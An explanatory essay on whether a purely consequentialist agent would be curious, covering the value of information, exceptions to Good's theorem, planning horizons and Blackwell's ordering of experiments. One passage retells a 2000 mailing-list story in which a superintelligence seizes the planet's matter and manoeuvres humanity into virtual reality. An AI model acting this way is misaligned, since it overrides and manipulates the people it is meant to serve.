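# Would a purely consequentialist agent be curious?

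## What does it mean to ask whether a consequentialist agent is curious?

A consequentialist agent picks actions by predicting their outcomes and ranking those outcomes, whatever its goals are. The term belongs to agent foundations, a branch of AI theory about how goal-directed systems behave in general, and it applies equally to a chess program, a person or an imagined superintelligence. Curiosity is a readiness to look into things, often without a use for the answer in mind. Humans are very curious, and by most accounts so are monkeys, rats and octopuses.

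Consequentialism and curiosity seem to conflict. An agent that does everything for the sake of some result needs a reason to investigate something, and most things it could investigate have no bearing on that result. People investigate such things anyway, and occasionally discover something very useful. So one might expect the agent to end up knowing less than a curious creature, and to do worse at its own goals because of it. The usual reply is that an agent good enough at calculating would investigate whenever the chance of a useful discovery justified it, without feeling any interest in the subject. The disagreement is partly about what such calculation can achieve and partly about what "consequentialist" and "curious" mean.

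### What the agent does

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the definition with the paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. People often predict that such a machine would improve its own intelligence if it could. That prediction assumes that the machine can forecast what happens if it improves itself and what happens if it doesn't, that it expects improving itself to lead to more paperclips eventually, that it ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips in them, and that it chooses the option with the better forecast. A machine that valued paperclips but could not foresee how greater intelligence would affect paperclip production would have no reason to become more intelligent.

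A bare ranking is not quite enough, because forecasts are usually uncertain. Suppose the machine prefers ten paperclips to five and five to none, and has to choose between five for certain and a 60% chance of ten (otherwise none). The order of preference doesn't settle it. The machine needs a utility function, a number for how much it wants each outcome, and it can then compare actions by their expected utility:

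EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome *o* if it takes action *a*, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. If utility is the number of paperclips, the machine gambles, because the gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the alternative has 5.

A chess program that searches ahead through moves and replies is a consequentialist within chess. Humans plan this way across domains. In Arbital's example, someone makes a chess move to win a game, which helps them win a tournament, get prize money, rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk. Curiosity is a more interesting question for agents that plan this widely, because a fact from one field can turn out to matter in another. Arbital uses the term "pseudoconsequentialist" for systems that behave as if they aimed at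 results but don't forecast anything. Natural selection is one, and a program that learns the video game Pong by repeating whatever won last time may be another.

"Consequentialist" here describes how an agent chooses its actions, not its ethical views. In moral philosophy, consequentialism is the theory that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. A paperclip maximizer has no opinion about rightness, and a person who thinks consequentialist ethics is badly wrong still reasons as a consequentialist when they go to the airport in order to be in Oxford later (Arbital's example).

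The airport has instrumental value, meaning that it helps bring about something else the traveller wants. Being in Oxford may have terminal value, meaning that the traveller wants it for its own sake, or it may also be a means to something else. A "purely" consequentialist agent never acts on an impulse that bypasses its predictions. A person turns toward a loud noise before thinking about it, but this agent would turn only because it predicted that doing so would lead to a better outcome.

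The definition doesn't restrict what the agent may want. Outcomes include the agent's own future states, so a utility function can assign value to knowing things. A consequentialist agent that wants above all to know how many species of beetle there are will go and count them. It is curious, at least about beetles, but only because we defined its goal that way. The open question is whether an agent whose goals don't mention knowledge, such as the paperclip maximizer, would ever investigate something like beetles.

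### Which curiosity?

Whether a purely consequentialist agent would be curious depends on what "curious" means. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, the AI researcher Nate Soares complains that people conflate three meanings. Curiosity can be a kind of fun that humans value for its own sake. It can be an evolved drive that led our ancestors to behave in certain adaptive ways. Or it can be a set of behaviours that are sometimes useful for working out what the world is like.

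If curiosity is defined as fun, the paperclip maximizer is not curious. This follows from the description of its goals, so no experiment or theorem could make the conclusion more certain.

If curiosity means an evolved drive, the question is about the agent's history and internal mechanisms. A rat sniffs around a new cage because doing so tended to help its ancestors reproduce in similar environments, not because it is estimating its own chances of leaving descendants. An engineered machine has no such ancestry, but training might still give it a similar drive, and Soares explicitly does not rule this out. However, a machine with a drive to explore regardless of the consequences it forecast would not be a pure consequentialist.

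The definition doesn't settle whether the agent would show curiosity as useful behaviour. By this Soares means behaviour such as noticing a surprise, or one's own confusion, and paying attention to it until one finds an explanation that helps to predict and steer the world. He thinks a capable AI would probably have to do this, but he denies that it must therefore enjoy it or value it as an end. He compares it to survival. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, so a coffee-fetching machine has reason to reject every plan in which it walks in front of a truck. It can reach that conclusion by reasoning, without any fear of death.

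The comparison is good, but it establishes something fairly narrow. Soares shows that an agent can need a behaviour without valuing it for its own sake. He doesn't show that an agent without the drive would investigate as often, or in as many of the right places, as an agent that has it. Trucks are an easy case because anyone can see in advance why walking in front of one is bad.

Watching the agent from outside may not help much either. A commenter under Soares's post argues that an agent which has learned the best possible policy for an unfamiliar environment could look curious to a naive observer while placing no intrinsic value on information. The observer would notice a difference only when the agent didn't investigate something they expected it to.

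Philosophers disagree about how broadly to use the word "curiosity". In *The Examined Life*, a draft paper, Jane Friedman (2026) uses it for the state a person is in whenever a question arises for them, including a question that comes up in the middle of a task and matters only to the task. She contrasts this with a narrow use that covers only an interest in the answer for its own sake.

The narrow use of "curiosity" is common. Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, starts from a definition of curiosity as "the intrinsic desire to know", which lets her describe AlphaZero, a chess program rewarded in training only for winning, as completely incurious even though it gains knowledge. Grimm (2008) quotes the epistemologist Alvin Goldman making the same distinction. Goldman attributes our interest in information to both curiosity and practical concerns. For example, people want to know what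 killed the dinosaurs out of curiosity, even though the answer would change nothing for them, but they want a doctor's diagnosis for practical reasons.

The boundary between curiosity and instrumental inquiry may be less sharp than Goldman's examples suggest. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, whose account Nagel summarises and disputes, holds that a curious person weighs a question against long-standing interests and values, while someone inquiring instrumentally weighs it against current goals. This makes curiosity a diluted form of ordinary inquiry. An agent that asked questions to serve goals it expected to have for centuries would be hard to classify on this account.

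A paperclip maximizer is obviously curious in Friedman's broad sense, since it wants to know things like what steel costs, and obviously not curious in the narrow sense. Neither classification settles what it would do if it met something odd with no visible connection to steel. The question worth arguing about is whether an agent that isn't curious in the narrow sense would find out as much of what is useful to it as one that is.

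### The exchange of 2000

In September 2000, subscribers to the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology, argued about whether a superintelligent AI would be curious while discussing why one would want to be friendly to humans. A poster who signed as Zero Powers imagined being such a machine and thought that human problems would seem puny next to the chance to go out and explore. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* that this was how an evolved human would feel, which is no guide to a superintelligence. The same day, another subscriber, Michael Lorrey, assumed that any superintelligence would be curious, as humans, dolphins and apes are. Yudkowsky answered that these were all evolved organisms and that nothing followed from them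 about a superintelligence.

Zero Powers then argued that a superintelligence content to sit around granting wishes would need to have almost no curiosity, and that nobody could build one like that, because without some internal motivation to seek knowledge, "all its knowledge would have to be force-fed". Yudkowsky agreed that the machine would seek knowledge but denied that it needed a separate motive to do so, since it would want the knowledge in order to grant the wishes better. In his view, goals and the ability to model reality would be enough, even if the machine felt no surge of pleasure at each new solar system.

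The thread went on for weeks, and by 24 September Yudkowsky was complaining that nobody in it distinguished subgoals from supergoals, roughly the distinction between instrumental and terminal value. On 30 September Emlyn (2000), in the same thread, told a story from the point of view of a superintelligence. Its builders had first tried making service to humans the prime motive, but in experiments that design never reached the level of an insect brain. Someone then tried "become more intelligent", which only confused the young machines. "Satisfy curiosity", with a built-in reward, finally worked. The resulting mind is bored, decides it needs the planet's matter for a bigger brain, and starts manoeuvring humanity into virtual reality to get people out of the way.

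Yudkowsky replied that curiosity was "a perfectly reasonable subgoal" of friendliness and so didn't need independent force. When Emlyn asked how, Yudkowsky answered that a mind needs curiosity to think, learn and discover, that it needs those to manipulate reality more efficiently, and that this efficiency lets it be friendly more efficiently. Yudkowsky added that subgoals are not desirable in themselves. They are regularities in plans, states of the world that reliably help the agent reach the state it really wants. If curiosity is a regularity of that kind, there would be no boredom in Emlyn's story, though a bigger brain might still look useful for other reasons. Zero Powers ended the exchange on 2 October by observing that the same efficiency would serve an unfriendly mind just as well. This is true, and it helps Yudkowsky's claim about curiosity, because it means an agent with nearly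 any goal has a reason to learn.

Emlyn's story also contained a worry that the chain of reasons didn't address, about how a mind too simple to plan could ever start planning. Others have raised it since. Loosemore (2005), in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, assumed an AI whose default motivation is curiosity, and claimed that without it the AI "just lies in the crib and dribbles". Another commenter under Soares's post grants that a superintelligence could plan its way into curious behaviour, but asks how it became superintelligent. These claims are about how to raise a mind, and they could be right even if a finished consequentialist agent had no use for a curiosity drive, a built-in motive that makes finding things out rewarding in itself.

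The chain is hard to apply to the finished agent because it concerns learning in general. Everyone in the thread could agree that a mind that learns does better than one that doesn't. But an agent has to decide whether to spend this afternoon studying a particular beetle, and for nearly every beetle it can truthfully say that it sees no connection to friendliness, paperclips, or anything else it wants.

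### The objection in premises

Put carefully, the case against the agent runs as follows.

1. A consequentialist agent investigates something only if it expects a payoff from doing so, in terms of the outcomes it wants, that exceeds the cost.
2. Some valuable knowledge shows no payoff beforehand.
3. Therefore a consequentialist agent does not go looking for that knowledge, and misses it.

"Valuable" here means valuable to the agent. A paperclip maximizer would have no reason to care about missing knowledge that mattered only to people who like beetles. The claim is that it ends up with fewer paperclips because it attends only to paperclips, while a creature that explores for fun would have come across some of the knowledge the maximizer needed.

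Yudkowsky and Soares set out a version of this themselves in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that knowledge often turns out to be useful in ways nobody could immediately foresee, and that this is probably why animals evolved curiosity. But they argue that an agent doesn't have to either enjoy discovery or have no interest in it. It can also estimate the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do if it learns something before choosing than if it chooses now.

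Whether that rescue works depends on which of two things "expects a payoff" means. Suppose the paperclip maximizer finds an unlabelled drum in its warehouse. It might expect a payoff from opening the drum because the drum could contain lubricant, which it would use on a press that is running dry. Or it might have no idea what is in the drum, but know that three of the last two hundred unlabelled containers held something worth more than the resources spent opening all two hundred. In that case, the expected payoff is an average over uses that the machine cannot name.

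If the phrase means a named use, the second premise is plainly true and the first is false, or at least unsupported. The expected-utility formula weights outcomes by their probabilities, and it doesn't require the agent to describe how the drum leads to the paperclips. The confusion is still understandable. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* concedes in a footnote that the textbook definition of the value of information does add up specific answers and the specific benefits of knowing them, and that a mind would have to build the more general kind of estimate on top of it.

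If the phrase also covers averages, the first premise is true, but the second becomes a much stronger claim. To defend it, the objector needs more than a discovery whose use nobody foresaw. They have to find knowledge that would have been valuable to the agent but belonged to no class of things the agent had any reason to think worth investigating.

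## When is information worth its cost to an agent that cares only about outcomes?

An agent that cares only about outcomes can calculate the value of information before getting it, and has a reason to get it when that value exceeds the cost.

Suppose the paperclip maximizer is deciding whether to dig for iron ore on a plot of land. Measured in thousands of paperclips, digging nets 40 if there is ore and −10 if there isn't, and walking away nets 0. The maximizer puts the probability of ore at 0.1. Without more information, digging has an expected value of 0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 10 = −5, so the maximizer would walk away.

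Now a surveyor offers to tell the machine for certain whether the ore is there. With probability 0.1 he will report ore, and the machine will dig and gain 40. With probability 0.9 he will report none, and it will not dig and will gain 0. So it expects 0.1 × 40 = 4 with the survey and 0 without it. The survey is worth 4, and the machine should buy it at any lower price.

In general, the net value of asking a question is

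V = Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) − max EU(a) − c

The sum is over the possible answers *e*, or at least those the agent has thought of. P(e) is the probability of getting answer *e*, EU(a | e) is the expected utility of action *a* given that answer, and "max" is the highest expected utility among the available actions. The agent then subtracts from this average the expected utility of the best action given what it knows now, and the cost of asking, *c*.

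Pettigrew (2024) points out in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that the cost may itself be uncertain, in which case the agent averages it like everything else. A positive V isn't enough to show that the agent should run the survey, because it might have something better to do. It has to compare the survey with other surveys and with activities that aren't inquiries. In Pettigrew's example, someone who could check the weather forecast could also make a sandwich.

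Most tests are less reliable than this surveyor. Suppose a soil test has a 20% chance of raising the machine's estimate of the probability of ore to 0.3, and otherwise lowers it to 0.05. (These average out at 0.1, the machine's current estimate. If the machine expected the test to raise its estimate on average, it should have raised the estimate already.) Digging breaks even at a probability of 0.2, since 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0, so the machine would dig only if its estimate rose to 0.3. Digging would then be worth 5, so the test is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1.

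A weaker test might move the estimate only to 0.05 or 0.15, with equal probability. Even at 0.15, digging is worth −2.5. The machine would walk away after either result, as it would have without the test, so the test is worth nothing.

### Free information

Under conditions that usually hold, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to be worse off for learning something that costs nothing. To prove this, let *b* be the action that looks best now.

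1. EU(b) = Σ P(e) × EU(b | e), because the present value of *b* is the average of its values after each possible answer.
2. For every answer, max EU(a | e) ≥ EU(b | e), because *b* is still available and the agent will drop it only for something at least as good.
3. Averaging over the answers gives Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ EU(b).
4. Since EU(b) is the same thing as max EU(a), V cannot be negative when *c* is 0.

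V is positive if some answer with a nonzero probability would remove *b* from the set of best actions.

Ahmed and Salow explain the inequality with a tax example in *Don't Look Now*. A government that wants the highest total income can apply one tax scheme nationwide or pick the best scheme for each state. Picking state by state can't lower the total, because no state does worse than under the national scheme. The possible answers to a question are like the states, and learning the answer lets the agent choose a separate action for each.

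True information sometimes leads to worse choices. Pettigrew imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to them, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so they plan to stay in. Then they learn that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so they go out, but it turns out to be windy and they get 6. They would have got 8 if they had stayed in. Still, they were right to check for rain. Before checking, they had a two-thirds chance of an option worth 10 and a one-third chance of one worth 8, which averages 9⅓, more than the 8 they would get without checking. The theorem is about that average and doesn't guarantee a better result on any particular day.

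### Hosiasson, Ramsey, Savage and Good

The people who first proved this were mostly trying to solve a puzzle about probability. Why is a probability based on a lot of evidence a better guide to action than one based on a little, if both are correctly calculated for the same event? *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the puzzle through C. D. Broad and John Maynard Keynes to A. J. Ayer, who posed it in 1957 about a bet on a horse called Eclipse. The probability that Eclipse wins given a champion jockey differs from the probability given everything known about the race. Ayer was attacking the view that probability is a logical relation between statements, which implies that both numbers are correct.

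Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, published an answer in the journal *Mind* in 1931. She compared two gamblers who face the same long series of bets, one of whom knows more about each case. Torsell illustrates her argument with a bag of coloured coins that land heads half the time on average, although red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue coins 30%. A gambler who knows only the average makes the same bet on every flip. A gambler who sees the colour can still make that bet every time, and will switch only when another bet has a higher expected gain, so the expected total is at least as high.

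Hosiasson had spent the academic year 1929–30 in Cambridge, where Frank Ramsey worked until his death in January 1930. She read and acknowledged his unpublished paper "Truth and Probability". Ramsey also proved that free knowledge is worth having, in two manuscript pages that Brian Skyrms found in 1986 and that were published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990). By then, Leonard Savage had proved the result independently in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and I. J. Good had set it out in a three-page note in 1967. The result is usually named after Good, although he cited partial anticipations. Hosiasson's paper got little attention, and the Gestapo murdered her in Vilnius in 1942.

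Pettigrew thinks the definition of what evidence is worth, which all of them gave, was a greater achievement than the inequality that follows from it. That seems right for the question of curiosity. Evidence is hardly ever free, so an agent can seldom use the theorem directly, but it can use the definition to compare what evidence is worth with what it costs. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, first allows that knowledge may be an end in itself, then sets that possibility aside because the proof gives an agent a reason to acquire knowledge even if it doesn't value knowledge for its own sake.

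### Information that changes nothing

The agent has that reason only for some knowledge. If every possible answer would leave it doing what it would have done anyway, the average in the formula equals the value of acting now, and V is just −c. Information that cannot change any decision its receiver will make is called non-instrumental. For most people, the cause of the dinosaurs' extinction is an example. The agent would be indifferent to such information if it were free, and would decline it if finding out took any time or energy.

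So the first premise of the objection is correct in a precise sense. An agent whose goals don't mention knowledge will spend time or other resources on getting an answer only if some possible answer would change what it does. Better calculation wouldn't change this, because it follows from calculating correctly. A curious person, by contrast, would spend resources on some answers that make no difference to anything they do.

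The weak soil test is a less familiar case because it is worth nothing to the machine even though its result bears on whether there is ore. Ramsey's note helps to explain when relevant information has value. He treated the payoff an agent expects from its best choice as a function of the probability it assigns to something. For the machine, the graph of this function is flat at 0 until the probability of ore reaches 0.2, then rises in a straight line to 40. A test replaces the machine's current probability with one of several possible new ones, which average out to the current one. The test's value is the average expected payoff at the new probabilities minus the expected payoff at the current one. A perfect survey moves the probability to 0 or 1, where the payoffs are 0 and 40, and the average payoff is 4. The weak test never raises the probability above 0.2, so the expected payoff stays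 at 0.

Ramsey's own graph had no flat stretch. He assumed that the agent adjusts something continuously, like a dial, so that any change in its probabilities slightly changes the best setting. For an agent like that, all evidence that bears on the question is worth something, though perhaps very little. If the machine had already started digging and was choosing how deep to go, even the weak test might be worth having. So an agent that makes mostly yes-or-no decisions will ignore more small clues than one that makes fine adjustments. (It may ignore too many if it values each clue separately, since several weak tests together could carry its estimate past 0.2.)

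Information can be valuable because of a decision the agent does not yet face. Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds when the agent is unsure which decision is coming, as long as it also takes account of anything it learns from finding out which one it faces. Suppose there is one chance in four that a better furnace will be running by the time the machine must choose, and that a find would then net 70 instead of 40. With that furnace, digging would break even at a probability of 0.125 and would be worth 2 at 0.15. The weak test has an even chance of moving the estimate to 0.15, so it would be worth 1 with the new furnace. Given the one-in-four chance of that furnace, the test is worth 0.25 now, even though it could not affect the decision the machine currently faces.

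Ahmed and Salow go further and argue that an agent can get the benefit without knowing anything. They defend the principle that a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. Learning the answer is the usual way to do that, but it isn't the only one. They imagine a gambler who can program a computer to place a bet according to what a coin is made of, even though the gambler can't observe the material and may never find out. The paperclip maximizer might likewise have a drill that digs only where there is ore, without reporting back. The drill would be worth 4, the same as the perfect survey, even though the maximizer would learn nothing about where the ore is.

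### When it is better not to look

The proof makes several assumptions, some of which are easy to overlook.

- The agent ranks actions by expected utility and has a single definite probability for each possibility.
- Looking changes neither the facts nor what the available actions are worth.
- The answer is true, and the possible answers don't overlap, so that exactly one of them can be correct.
- The agent is certain that it will respond properly. It will conditionalize, which means adopting the probabilities that it already thought right on the supposition of that answer, and then it will choose the best action.

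An ordinary expected-utility maximiser meets the first condition by definition, but some philosophers think rational agents need not. Lara Buchak has developed a theory in which an agent may give extra weight to worse outcomes. Her *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) argues that the risk of misleading evidence is sometimes not worth taking. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) uses the example of a lottery with 100 tickets. The agent can have $1,000 whatever its ticket, or take a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest.

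The gamble pays $1,090 on average, so an ordinary maximiser who cared only about the money would take it. The risk-weighted agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. It therefore values the gamble at 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000, or about $990, and takes the safe $1,000. If it learned that its ticket was between 1 and 11, it would switch to the gamble, which it would then value at about $1,653. If it learned that the ticket was above 11, both options would pay the same. Learning this before choosing would therefore give the agent the same payoffs as taking the gamble, so it would pay nearly $10 not to be told.

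An agent has imprecise beliefs when it has a range of probabilities for a claim instead of a single one. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem also doesn't carry over to such agents under the plausible existing theories of how they should choose.

Ellsberg's urn, a classic puzzle that Pettigrew uses, shows how an agent that judges each bet by its worst case can have reason to avoid free evidence. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet on yellow or black has exactly a two-thirds chance of winning, while a bet on yellow or red has a chance anywhere between one-third and one. The agent therefore chooses yellow or black. Now suppose it can first learn whether the drawn ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of red is at least one-third but the chance of black could be zero, so the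 agent switches to yellow or red. By the agent's current estimate, hearing the answer would cut its worst-case chance of winning from two-thirds to one-third. Bradley and Steele prefer theories that allow such an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that require it to.

Both kinds of agent still act only on forecasts of outcomes, so they are consequentialist in the broad sense. The theorem's guarantee covers only agents that maximise expected utility with definite probabilities, and even they can violate its other conditions. When they do, they decline to look because they predict that looking would make things worse. This does not support the objection, which was about agents failing to seek useful knowledge.

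The simplest such case is an observation that affects the outcome. Skyrms takes an example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed. He lights it beforehand to check that it is dry, which uses it up. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who could first find out who the villain is. That would spoil the novel, so they rationally prefer to choose without knowing. A commenter under Schwarz's post suggests treating a novel with a known ending as a different option from the same novel with an unknown one. The agent makes the same choice under either description. If it counts the lost suspense as a cost, the formula gives the right result, but the assumption that the information was free is false.

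Some of Schwarz's other cases are harder to treat as hidden costs. In one, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes someone would take if they had no evidence favouring either, and puts $1 in that box. Choosing blind therefore gets them the dollar. A friend then offers a note that names the box with the money and is 90% likely to be right. If they read the note, they will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. The usual calculation leaves out this loss because it gives each box its present expected value, without accounting for the fact that whichever box they take blind contains the dollar. An ordinary maximiser could face this setup, though it is an unusual one.

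Another of his cases depends on a different theory, evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would indicate about the world as well as by what it causes. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a visible $1,000. A predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if it predicted that the agent would take the box alone. Skyrms and Schwarz both show that an agent following evidential decision theory would refuse a free look inside the box, because it would take both after looking, and being an agent that does so is a sign that the box is empty.

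Inexact observation can leave an agent worse off even when no predictor is involved. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock face with 60 unmarked positions and an observer who can tell at a glance where the hand points, but only to within one position either way. The observer can bet on an odd number or an even number for 60 cents each, and a winning bet pays $1. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so the observer bets on even and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so it is better not to glance.

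This depends on the observer not knowing exactly what their evidence is, since anyone who knew that the glance had left exactly 52, 53 and 54 open could infer that 53 was correct. Ahmed and Salow accept that this description of perception is disputed. If it is right, an ordinary expected-utility maximiser could be in the observer's position. A machine that logged its sensor readings and reasoned from the log probably wouldn't be, because each reading would be a distinct answer.

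The exception most likely to matter in practice is doubt about one's own future reasoning. In Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*, Ann can bet on the second flip of a coin that may be biased, and can see the first flip before she chooses. If the first lands heads, the right probability for another heads is two-thirds, and a bet that wins or loses $1 is worth a third of a dollar to her. She can also make a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10. It is worth −$2 at those odds, but would look attractive if she became 90% confident of heads. If Ann thinks she will overreact in this way with probability ε, seeing the first flip is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε. She does better not to see it if ε is more than 1/7.

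Ann only has to think the mistake likely enough, even if she never makes it. Neth argues that nobody has good grounds for being certain that they will always update correctly. He suggests that some people may turn down medical tests for this reason, since they or their doctor might read too much into a small change. He adds that any agent with a physical form can malfunction, including an AI. The paperclip maximizer would have the same reason to refuse the weak soil test, even if it were free, if it thought it might misread a result of 0.15 as 0.3 and start digging.

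## Can such an agent pay for knowledge whose use it cannot name?

When the paperclip maximizer considered paying for a survey, it knew what it would do with each answer. The objection concerns cases where the agent has no such plan. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Someone notices an odd patch of dirt but has no reason to think it important. They dig anyway, just to know, and find buried treasure. It is hard to see why an agent that only calculates consequences would dig there.

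Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can only make up such a story because they already sense that some kinds of things are worth investigating. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes almost anyone get up and look, a discoloured patch of ground makes them slightly curious, and nobody wakes up wondering why their hand is still attached to their wrist. Evolution tuned these reactions over a huge number of cases in which looking either helped or didn't.

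A mind without the reactions could learn from the same cases by reasoning about them. It could review past instances of successful curiosity and form the concept of "information that is later valuable for non-obvious reasons". It could then work out which sorts of things tend to supply such information and adopt a policy, such as investigating every mysterious squawk but checking discoloured ground only when that takes little effort. It could adjust the policy as results came in.

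Suppose that of the last 100 unusual patches anyone dug up, two held something worth 200 (in thousands of paperclips, as before) and the rest held nothing. When the maximizer comes across another, walking past gains it nothing, while looking has a 2% chance of gaining 200. Looking is therefore worth up to 0.02 × 200 = 4, and the maximizer should look whenever doing so means giving up less than that. The figure is an upper limit because the maximizer may need to use resources to exploit a find, and may not recognise one when it sees it.

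As with the unlabelled drum, the machine doesn't need to know what the useful thing would be. The formula needs only two possible answers here, "something useful" and "nothing useful", and the answer will be "nothing useful" 98 times in 100.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do this better than humans do. Natural selection needed millions of examples to build an emotion, and it built human curiosity long before there was any science. People were satisfied for ages with the story that Thor throws lightning bolts, and students are often bored by the mathematics of the real explanation, although it is far more useful. This is good evidence that human curiosity is a poor guide to what is worth learning, at least in the modern world. It is weaker evidence about how good a guide a calculation would be, which depends on where the 2% comes from.

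### How far ahead the agent counts

Some knowledge becomes useful only after a long wait. Suppose the maximizer must give up 5 units of value to learn a certain fact about beetles, and each year there is a 3% chance that the fact will turn out to be worth 20. The expected gain is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 a year, so the maximizer breaks even after a little more than eight years. If it counts only the next five years, the expected gain is 3 and it should not learn the fact, but if it counts the next twenty, the expected gain is 12 and it should.

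The beetles are the same in both cases, and so are the machine's goals and beliefs about them. The only difference is the planning horizon, which is how far into the future the agent counts outcomes. An agent with a short horizon will ignore a lot of knowledge that a curious creature would pick up, and given the outcomes it counts, it will be right to do so.

The totals assume that a paperclip in twenty years is worth as much as one today. If the machine discounts future paperclips at 5% a year, the twenty-year total falls to about 7.5, still more than the machine gives up to learn the fact. At 12%, the total never exceeds 5, however many years it includes. If the fact can produce a gain only once, the undiscounted total over twenty years is about 9.

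However, the machine might do better to wait. If it can look the fact up when a need arises, it has only about a 46% chance of having to do so in those twenty years, so waiting reduces the expected cost from 5 to about 2.3 without losing any of the gains. The argument for learning early therefore applies only to knowledge that would otherwise arrive too late, or that the agent wouldn't know to look for. If some beetle secretes an excellent sealant, a machine that has never heard of the beetle won't look it up when a press starts leaking. A machine that knows only that the beetle makes something sticky can leave the chemistry until then. So an agent with a long horizon has more reason to learn a little about many things than to study each thoroughly in advance.

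Yudkowsky and Soares give an extreme example of a long horizon. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend its first million years and one galaxy trying every plausible kind of cheesecake once, then make the best kind forever. This research would use only a billionth of its galaxies. They add that while using up that galaxy, the machine would also have explored every technology with the slightest chance of helping.

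### Ranking sources without knowing the use

An agent can sometimes tell which of two sources of information is better without any idea what it will use them for. Pettigrew notes that the standard reference in economics on the value of evidence is the statistician David Blackwell's 1951 paper "Comparison of Experiments". Blackwell asked when one experiment is at least as valuable as another for every decision that might depend on the result.

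His answer is that experiment A is at least as good as experiment B for every decision exactly when someone could simulate B's results by adding noise to A's. Adding noise means changing A's result at random, without using any further information about the facts.

The two soil tests from the ore example show how this works. The stronger one raised the machine's estimate of the probability of ore from 0.1 to 0.3 a fifth of the time, and otherwise lowered it to 0.05. The weaker one moved it to 0.15 or 0.05 with equal probability. Suppose the machine runs the stronger test and relabels each low result "high" with probability 3/8.

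1. "High" now comes up 0.2 + 0.8 × 3/8 = 0.5 of the time.
2. When it does, the probability of ore is (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.05) / 0.5 = 0.15.
3. When "low" comes up, the probability of ore is still 0.05.

These are exactly the results of the weaker test, so anyone who has the stronger test can imitate the weaker one, act as they would have on its results, and do equally well on average. They may do better by using the original results. This holds whether they are deciding where to dig, what to pay for the land, or something about ore that nobody has thought of yet. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if no such relabelling exists, B is the better experiment for some decision.

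This gives a consequentialist agent a reason for some habits that look like curiosity for its own sake. It chooses a sharp camera over a blurred one at the same price. It also keeps raw measurements instead of a summary when storage is free, because it can produce the summary from them later.

But the ordering leaves most pairs of experiments unranked. Suppose one test is always positive when there is ore, but is also positive half the time when there is none. A second test is never positive without ore, but misses half of all deposits. With the original payoffs (40 for finding ore, −10 for digging and finding none), a positive result on the first test raises the probability of ore only to about 0.18. That is below the 0.2 at which digging breaks even, so the test is worth nothing. The second test has a 5% chance of proving that there is ore, so it is worth 0.05 × 40 = 2.

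If finding the ore brought in 400, the first test would instead be worth more than the second. The machine would dig without any test, and would still dig after a negative result on the second test, so that test would be worth nothing. The first test would be worth 4.5, because in 45% of cases it would save the machine a wasted dig that costs 10. An agent that doesn't know which situation it will be in has to guess how likely each is.

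Blackwell's ordering also compares experiments by what they reveal about one set of possibilities. It can rank two ore tests, but it can't rank an ore test against a study of beetles unless one would also reveal everything the other does. The ordering doesn't measure how much an experiment is worth, so the agent can't compare that worth with the cost. The agent can use it to choose between two microscopes that cost the same, but not to decide whether to buy one.

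### Choosing the class, and starting without a record

The machine needs something like the record of odd patches for that, and it has to decide which record applies. The patch in front of it belongs with odd patches, but also with patches near a road and with things the machine noticed on a Tuesday, and each of these classes has its own average.

Suppose 20 of the 100 odd patches had loose soil, and both finds were among those 20. By that record, inspecting a loose patch is worth up to 20 (0.1 × 200), and inspecting a firm one is worth roughly nothing. An agent that grouped all the odd patches together would value each at 4. It would waste most of its digging, and if inspecting a patch cost 5, it would never inspect even the loose ones. But it can't keep dividing patches into smaller classes, because every patch is unique in some respect and a class with one member has no record. Philosophers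 call this the reference class problem. An agent can treat it partly as an empirical question by checking which ways of sorting past cases would have predicted the finds. But it can only test distinctions it has thought of, and with only two finds, it might easily settle on a coincidence.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the machine pokes at its surroundings because experience has shown that this is useful in the long run. That experience must come from earlier exploration, and a new agent has done none. With no experience to draw on, it has to rely on its prior, the probabilities it starts with.

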